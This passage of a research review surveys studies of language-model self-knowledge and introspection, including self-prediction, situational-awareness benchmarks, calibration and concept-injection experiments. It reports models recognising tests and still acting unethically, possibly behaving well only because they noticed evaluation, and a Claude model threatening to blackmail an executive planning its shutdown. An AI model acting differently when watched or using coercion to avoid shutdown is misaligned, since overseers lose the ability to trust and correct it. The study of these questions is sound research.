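Blandfort and Pawar suggest why success might be limited to single answers. A model computes something about an answer while processing the prompt, and training can teach it to report that. It never computes how often it gives in across a thousand conversations, so to report that rate it would need a record of its behaviour, which a developer could supply.

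Four models trained on such records got better at the particular kind of prediction they practised. But the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### Habits that nobody described to the model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether a model could describe a habit it had learned only from examples. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated their three experiments with open models. In the first, they trained a model to choose risky gambles over safe rewards. In the second, the model learned to write code with security flaws. In the third, it learned to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word, such as "ring", without realising there was a game.

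The researchers then asked the model, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was, and which word it wanted the user to say.

| Habit | Answers that described the habit |
|---|---|
| Choosing risky gambles | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% |

These figures come from training that adjusted every layer of the network. Adjusting a single layer in a very limited way worked nearly as well.

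The models must have learned something that affected both what they did and what they said about it. But Song and colleagues point out that the original training data may already link insecure code with descriptions of insecure code. Training on the code could then make the descriptions more likely without the model examining itself.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by choosing the habits at random. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on decisions by 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each agent chose the option with the higher score

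$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on one attribute and $\omega_i$ is a random weight between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the flats differ in nothing else. A flat that scores 0.9 for ceilings and 0.8 for area gets $72 - 32 = 40$. One that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets $40 - 4 = 36$, so Macbeth takes the first.

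The training examples never mentioned the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered, their answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not seen the decisions, gave answers that correlated with those same weights at 0.10 and −0.01. Training the models to report the weights of some agents raised the correlations for other agents to 0.74 and 0.75.

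The weights were arbitrary, so common sense and stored text can't explain this result. One could still object that the model has learned about Macbeth and not about itself. The weights guide its choices when it plays Macbeth, but it could use the same information to predict the choices of somebody else playing the part.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used the same task to compare performance with self-description. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, and the weights revealed by their choices had a correlation of about 0.9 with the intended ones. Only the largest model showed signs of describing the new weights accurately, and two smaller ones tended to report the opposite of the truth.

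In a longer look at the largest model, the two abilities developed at different times.

| Stage of training | How well its choices fitted the intended weights | How well its reports fitted its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A model can therefore make good decisions by a rule it can't accurately describe. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can do a task well without being able to report how it does so. However, the task is simple, and the correlations at the earlier stage show that the model's choices also had some room for improvement.

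### Knowing what kind of system one is

Tests of situational awareness cover facts such as what a language model can influence and which stage of development it is in. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* described an early version of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and reported that only the most capable models did better than chance. Rudolf Laine and colleagues presented the full dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions, in *Me, Myself, and AI* (2024). Some questions test whether a model knows facts about itself, while others require it to act on those facts.

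*Me, Myself, and AI* reports that all 19 models in a summary of its results beat chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 54 per cent. Random answers would score 27.4 per cent, and the researchers estimated that a very good performance would score 90.7 per cent, so the best model covered about 42 per cent of the distance between chance and a very good performance.

TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness* page gives a more recent score of 85 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. According to *SAD*, a guide to running the test, this is for a shorter version with only five of the 16 tasks. The missing tasks may be harder or easier than these five, so the difference between 54 and 85 doesn't measure progress. Claude Opus 4.5 is older than Anthropic's current models.

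*AwarenessBench* (2026) tests 18 models with 14,381 questions on metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The best model scored above the human average overall, but most models scored far below people on metacognition and self-awareness. A model that knows a lot about language models may still know little about its own performance.

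A lookup table could also supply much of the knowledge these tests measure. A model can store the sentence "I am a large language model" without linking it to anything else it knows. The parts of SAD that require a model to act on its situation are more demanding, because one fact then has to affect many different responses.

### Recognising a test

SAD also includes questions on whether a text comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. A high score on a balanced set of examples can be misleading, because tests are rare in practice and most of the conversations a model flags as tests may be false alarms.

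The post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports work by Google DeepMind researchers on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was artificial and then behaved unethically anyway. It might treat unethical behaviour as part of the exercise if it described the scenario as a puzzle or simulation, but it avoided the unethical behaviour if it described the scenario as a trap. Even when it thought someone was evaluating it, it behaved unethically about a quarter of the time.

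Gemini's view of its situation therefore affected its actions, which a stored sentence about being an AI would not do. But a model can detect that a story is contrived without any information about itself, as a reader can with a bad novel. Self-location also requires the model to infer that it is the system being tested.

Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested also complicates the other tests of self-knowledge. Several frontier models behaved almost perfectly in Blandfort and Pawar's longer tasks, which may reflect how they usually behave or may mean they noticed the test. If they noticed, a prediction that they would misbehave in ordinary use could be correct even though the test results contradicted it.

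### Foreseeing success

Models can also predict whether they will succeed at a task. A model is calibrated if it succeeds on 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of success, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration alone doesn't make the predictions useful. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right is perfectly calibrated if it gives itself a 60 per cent chance on every question, but those predictions don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

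Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2022. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they found that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers, and that several models could be trained to predict whether they knew an answer. Binder and colleagues say the study also tested whether a model could predict this about itself better than other models could, with mixed but generally positive results.

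Later evidence is less favourable to privileged access. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a predictor trained on several models' past answers did about as well as predictors built from one model's internal activity. The obvious explanation is that questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the others.

One of Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations supports this explanation. Models had to predict their own success rates in different exam subjects. When they had only a description, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.06. When they saw the questions, it rose to 0.43, but it was almost as high (0.40) when they predicted the success of AI agents in general. The average success of other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. Only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to one model.

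For a task like this, an agent needs a good model of difficulty more than a model of itself. Self-knowledge matters more when the agent has unusual weaknesses, because a general model of difficulty would miss them.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Some of the most capable current models often give a wrong answer when they could decline. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate", is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis reported the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) and the rates for the other three models in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026).

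| Model and setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

In November 2026 the firm ranked Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so high capability can coexist with a strong tendency to guess. It is less clear that the models which guess don't know when they are ignorant. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points, and declining earns nothing. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains from answering if

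$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose a model's estimates of its chances of answering correctly are exactly right. Of 100 questions, it has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each of 40, a 40 per cent chance on each of 30 and a 10 per cent chance on each of the other 30.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
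| None | 51 | 49 | 0 | 100% |
| One third of a point | 48 | 22 | 30 | 42% |
| One point | 36 | 4 | 60 | 6% |

The model has the same self-knowledge in all three rows. If developers train a model on tests that give no credit for declining to answer, they reward it for guessing even when it can tell it will probably be wrong.

A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either. A model that can't estimate its chances of being right could answer ten of these questions at random and decline the other 90. It would average about five right and five wrong, for a guessing rate of 5 per cent. The two cautious models differ in their accuracy on the questions they answer, which is 90 per cent for the one that can estimate its chances and about 50 per cent for the one that can't.

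Leading models differ much more in how often they guess than in general ability, which suggests that training and instructions about when to answer matter a great deal. To find out how much of the guessing comes from missing self-knowledge, researchers could ask each model to estimate its chance of being right before it answers, reward it for accurate estimates, and then make it answer every question. If a model that guesses often gave low estimates for the questions it got wrong, the incentive to answer would better explain its guessing. High estimates for those questions would mean that it didn't know when it was likely to be wrong.

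### Does self-knowledge rise with capability?

Whether more capable models know more about themselves depends on the kind of self-knowledge. Stronger models do better on tests of facts about AI systems and their circumstances. *AwarenessBench* also found that more advanced models scored higher overall, though better language modelling or reasoning did not always bring better awareness.

Special training can greatly change how a model's size affects its ability to describe its own habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a model different hidden habits, then trained a single add-on to make each copy describe its own. They tested it on copies with new habits. Without the add-on, models of every size described their habits less than 10 per cent of the time.

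| Test | Relation to size or capability |
|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, far below that of the stronger models |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Of the Qwen3 models, only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately |
| Shenoy and colleagues, with the add-on | Accuracy rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion |
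| Shenoy and colleagues, without it | Under 10% at every size |
| Song and colleagues | No sign of privileged access, even in the largest models |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Frontier models' correlation was 0.02 higher for self-reports, well within the margin of error |

Larger models seem better at learning to describe themselves, but they don't reliably do it without a reason. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison is the most relevant to current systems because it includes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Their margin of error runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement with capability remains possible.

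### Three sources of self-knowledge

Text about AI systems is the simplest source of a model's self-knowledge. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of chatbots can say what chatbots tend to do. This explains why GPT-4's base version, which wasn't trained with human feedback to be an assistant, beat chance on SAD, and why models' descriptions of themselves fit other models almost as well. But it can't explain how a model reports random weights that no text contained.

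Developers also deliberately teach models about their identity. Binder and colleagues give "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" as an example of a fact that probably comes from training data or instructions. Such training can also make self-reports less accurate. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that when a model denies having an internal state, this may only show that developers trained it to say so. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, many models said they would never take certain harmful actions, but gave more informative answers about AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one such question about itself when it didn't reason first, but answered it when it did, so a refusal doesn't show that a model has nothing to report.

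General skill at prediction could also produce self-knowledge, which fits the argument that better reasoners can draw more conclusions about themselves. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that a model has to predict what people expect of it in order to respond well to them. The post has no experiment that separates this kind of self-knowledge from ordinary knowledge of how people treat AI systems. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, reasoning improved some models' predictions about themselves but improved their predictions about other models by a similar amount.

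The three sources account for most of what models say about themselves, but they don't explain the results with random weights. In those experiments, the training that changed the model's decisions also changed its reports, and in the Qwen3 experiment the decisions changed first. The smaller Qwen3 models could have used internal information about their preferences to choose, without being able to put it into words. The Sokoban agent contains predictions of its own moves, though it can't say anything. A model that can't describe a fact about itself may therefore still represent that fact internally.

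## Looking inside language models for the source of self-knowledge

A delivery robot could report its battery charge correctly by reading a clock. If it leaves the depot fully charged at eight every morning and always drives the same route, the time of day predicts the charge well. But if a mechanic fits a half-charged battery, the report will be wrong, because the charge never affected the report. A language model could use a similar shortcut to make correct statements about itself. To find out, researchers change the model's internal activity and check whether its reports change to match.

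### What a correct report leaves open

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for introspective awareness. Two of them are that the model's description of its internal state must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model says it is a transformer because its developers trained it to say so, the description is accurate but not grounded.

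The influence must also stay inside the model. A model that has mentioned bridges in three answers in a row can infer from its own text that something is making it do so, but any reader could infer the same. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate the activity pattern for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin naturally with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word.

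Lindsey doesn't demonstrate the last condition directly, but tests for it by asking the model a question that it can't answer just by saying the stimulated word, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought.

### Concept injection

The method starts by finding an activity pattern for a concept. To get one for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activity just before it answered. Subtracting the average activity for the same request with other words leaves a concept vector:

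$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}.$$

Lindsey then added this vector to the model's activity at one layer during a different conversation, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v_{\text{bread}}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. In that conversation, the researcher tells the model that some trials include an injected thought and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports a detection before mentioning the concept, names the concept correctly and stays coherent.

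Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words, using the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

If the injection is too weak, the model usually denies detecting anything. If it is too strong, the concept dominates its response, and a model injected with "vegetables" may reply that fruits and vegetables are good for it. A model injected with "ocean" can also deny detecting a thought and then add that the ocean remains calm. When Lindsey injected the vector in later layers, the model sometimes said the word before remarking on it.

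Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in the study, which tested only models older than Anthropic's current ones. Among the rest, success was not strongly related to general capability. Versions trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes gave many false alarms, and base models did no better than chance. The explanation in the prompt helped. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

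### A circuit that answers "no" by default

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how an injection leads to a report in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The model detected about 39 per cent of injections at layer 37.

The researchers found two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool identifies in the network. Features they call gates are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, respond to injections in particular directions and suppress the gates. When enough evidence carriers are active, the gates turn off and the model can answer "yes".

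To test this account, the researchers injected concepts while holding the top 200 gates at the levels they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model's ability to name the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Detecting a change and identifying it therefore depend on largely separate mechanisms.

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". If so, reversing a vector that triggers detection should push the model towards "no". The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in each direction. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs, which a single "yes" direction could not produce.

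### The part played by post-training

Gemma's base version produced reports of an injected thought about as often in trials with one as in trials without one, where the rate was about 42 per cent. To find out when the ability to tell these trials apart appears, the researchers examined OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

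| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released version trained on example answers | −11.5 |
| The same version, trained further on preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| The same version, trained further with DPO | +14.4 |
| The same version, trained with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model, trained directly with DPO | +8.4 |

Each subject in the training data produced some of the effect by itself, and none was necessary. Training a model to give better answers can therefore give it a way to detect changes in its own activity, even when nobody trains for that. The researchers don't know why comparing answers has this effect.

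The model also detects more than it normally reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activity that leads it to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a bias vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's activity in every conversation. The vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, without any false alarms. It seems to work mainly by making the model more likely to report what the existing circuit detects.

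### Can the report bypass the state?

An injection could cause an accurate report without the model monitoring anything. A vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model may name bread only because of that effect. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett formalised this objection in a LessWrong post in November 2025 and called it causal bypassing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises them as arguing that detecting an injection is a stronger test than identifying the injected concept, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.

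However, a model could seem to detect injected thoughts only because injections make it more likely to say "yes" to everything. Victor Godet found that injections in Mistral-22B shifted its answers to absurd questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, about as much as its answers about injected thoughts. Lindsey found no such effect on control questions in Opus 4.1, so the problem depends on the model.

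In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking about it. Only the stored results of that earlier processing could carry any trace of the injection. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt included a document on how a model could access its earlier states, these figures rose to 39.9 and 0.8 per cent.

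Even when the model's final answer was "no", its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of the injection. The researchers read the model's provisional answer at each layer and found that the difference between injected and ordinary trials peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then shrank sharply. A test based only on final answers can therefore miss information the model has.

The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts had been present. Telling nine equally likely concepts apart takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and with the best prompt the model's answers carried 1.66 bits. It was almost always right about "programming" and never right about "cats" or "bread".

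It is hard to explain the effect of the wording by better self-knowledge. Qwen was most accurate, at 84 per cent, when the question was vague and followed meaningless filler text. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers changed more than its answers about injections did. Some of the effect may therefore be general uncertainty.

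### Asking where instead of whether

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids yes-or-no questions. Its prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A vector for bread might make "bread" or "yes" more likely, but there is no reason it would make "6" more likely when the injection is at the sixth word and "7" more likely when it is at the seventh. The researchers score only the first token of the model's response, so it can't infer the answer from text it has already written.

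| Model | Names the right position after an injection | Answers "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The researchers chose concepts that these models had located well in earlier trials, so the rates would be lower for random concepts. Random patterns of the same size produced accuracy below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

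Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers strongly affects whether the model reports a position. One or two heads in a later layer mostly determine which position it names. In one test, the researchers set the first group's activity to what it had been during an injection at one word, and the second group's to what it had been during an injection at a different word. The models named the word used for the second group in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the word used for the first in 3 to 5 per cent.

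*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single attention head mattered much for detection in Gemma3-27B. This result may differ from Zou and colleagues' because their task requires the model to bring information from ten places to the point where it answers, which is what attention heads do.

This design handles the "yes" shortcut well, but researchers still dispute what the models are doing. Singh and colleagues argue that such results are consistent with generic anomaly detection. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity counts as introspection if the report depends on that activity and isn't a direct translation of it. Both could be right about the mechanism. An anomaly detector qualifies as a self-model on the broad definition, but it is more like a warning light than a battery gauge, because it indicates that something is unusual and little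 about the model's ordinary condition.

A model might also infer the anomaly from the text. With "bread" active, a conversation that never mentions bread could look surprising, and the model could conclude that something is wrong. As a control, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, had the model read a transcript of the experiment and judge whether the model in the transcript had received an injection. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, their evidence suggests that such inference accounts for some but not all of the behaviour. They also found that models can detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

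### Reports on ordinary activity

A model that can detect an injected pattern may still be unable to report its normal activity. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active one of their own neurons was at a given word. After standard training, the reports closely matched the neuron's real activity on new text.

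The researchers then overwrote the neuron with a random value, and most of the models' reports did not match the new value. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from the surrounding text, like the robot that estimates its charge from the clock. The main exception was neurons in early layers at words close to the question, where the correlation between the reported and overwritten values reached 0.86.

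Training on overwritten values as well as natural ones removed most of the bypass and made reports of natural activity more accurate on unfamiliar material such as Bengali text. But the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that were absent from the training. In one version of standard training, the researchers left the model unchanged while it read the text and adapted it only for the question. The model then did no better than chance on overwritten values, so the unmodified model apparently doesn't make this information available for report.

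Naphade and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind a more natural ability, predicting one's choice in an ethical dilemma before reasoning it through. They compared a run in which Qwen3-32B predicted its choice with one in which it chose immediately. The two runs diverged at layer 60, where the model spread its attention more widely over the prompt when predicting. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate run produced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two answers. They call the wider spread "attention diffusion" and suggest that it leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. This fits the simpler explanation of their behavioural result, that asking the model to predict its choice just makes it think more carefully.

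They also showed how a model can get better at predicting its own answers without being trained to predict them. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with arbitrary words. It then became better at answering questions about what its first or second word would be. The training may simply have linked each word to the text of its prompt, so that any question containing that text leads the model to produce the word.

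### Where a model stores what it can report

Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3-32B model learned to choose well for fictional characters before it could describe the preferences behind its choices. The researchers removed the effect of training one layer at a time and found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network by the time the reports became accurate. They suggest that a preference must be available early enough for the network's existing machinery to put it into words.

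A second experiment supports this. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences badly after training that changed all 40 of its layers. When the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much better.

They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same character's preferences from the same examples and chose well, but only one reported the preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups, while contributions to choosing peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters and at layer 49 in the others.

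The accurate reporters therefore seem to use some of the same stored preferences for both tasks, much as the delivery robot can use the same energy consumption figure on every route.

The link between a habit and its description can be very simple. Betley and colleagues' models described habits that they had learned only from examples. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this ability sometimes remains when training changes only a single added bias vector. In those cases, the same fixed vector can produce both the habit and the model's description of it.

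The vector causes both the behaviour and the description, so their match isn't a coincidence, but this doesn't show that the model observes its own behaviour. A constant push towards the idea of risk could make a model choose gambles and also call itself a risk-taker, without either affecting the other. The description would be accurate and would change if the vector changed, but it could still be a direct translation of the model's internal state into words.

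### Does the machinery help with ordinary tasks?

If self-monitoring improves performance, disabling it should make a model worse at ordinary tasks. No study appears to have disabled the circuit that detects injections and then measured the model's performance on such tasks.

The closest experiment removes a much broader set of representations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activity a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later. The space of these patterns, which they call the J-space, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

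This space is important for reports about injected concepts. The researchers split concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Although the inside part carried only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance, it led the model to report the concept much more often than the outside part did.

To test what else depends on the J-space, they removed its ten most active patterns at each position across a range of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They left in place the words the model was about to say, so the removal would affect its reasoning more than its output.

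| Task | Result of the most extensive removal |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions answered without written reasoning | Accuracy near zero |
| Summaries, translation and sonnets | Well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Multiple-choice exams, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment | About the same as before |

The model's performance on school mathematics problems also fell less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

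These losses are large, but they don't measure the value of self-monitoring, because most of the removed content has nothing to do with the model itself. For example, to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model first has to represent "spider", and the removal disrupts that step. The J-space also contains some signs of self-monitoring, such as "fictional" when Claude plays another character, but the experiment removed these along with everything else.

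Removing a narrower set of patterns changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model normally never does, and its J-space contains words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The model's view of its situation influenced its choice, as with Gemini, but the test did not measure skill.

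The indirect evidence mostly suggests that ordinary competence doesn't depend on this machinery. Base models predict text well without a working detection circuit. Atkinson and colleagues' inaccurate reporters chose as well as the accurate ones, and Tang and colleagues' models used neurons whose activity they couldn't report. Learning to predict their own activity barely changed small networks' accuracy on their main task. Better reasoning doesn't reliably bring better self-monitoring either. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, couldn't detect how long its own reasoning was.

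Improving detection may even make models worse in other ways. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa (2026) trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that the training made them worse at refusing harmful requests.

One of Lindsey's experiments shows how self-monitoring might be useful. The researchers inserted an unrelated word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's answer to a question. When asked about it, the model responded that the answer was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the inserted word, it accepted the answer as intended. The model was apparently checking the word against its own earlier activity. An agent with this ability could disown text that someone else put in its record, or catch its own mistake before acting on it. The experiment measured only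 whether the model disowned the word, so it is still unknown whether the check improves the model's work.
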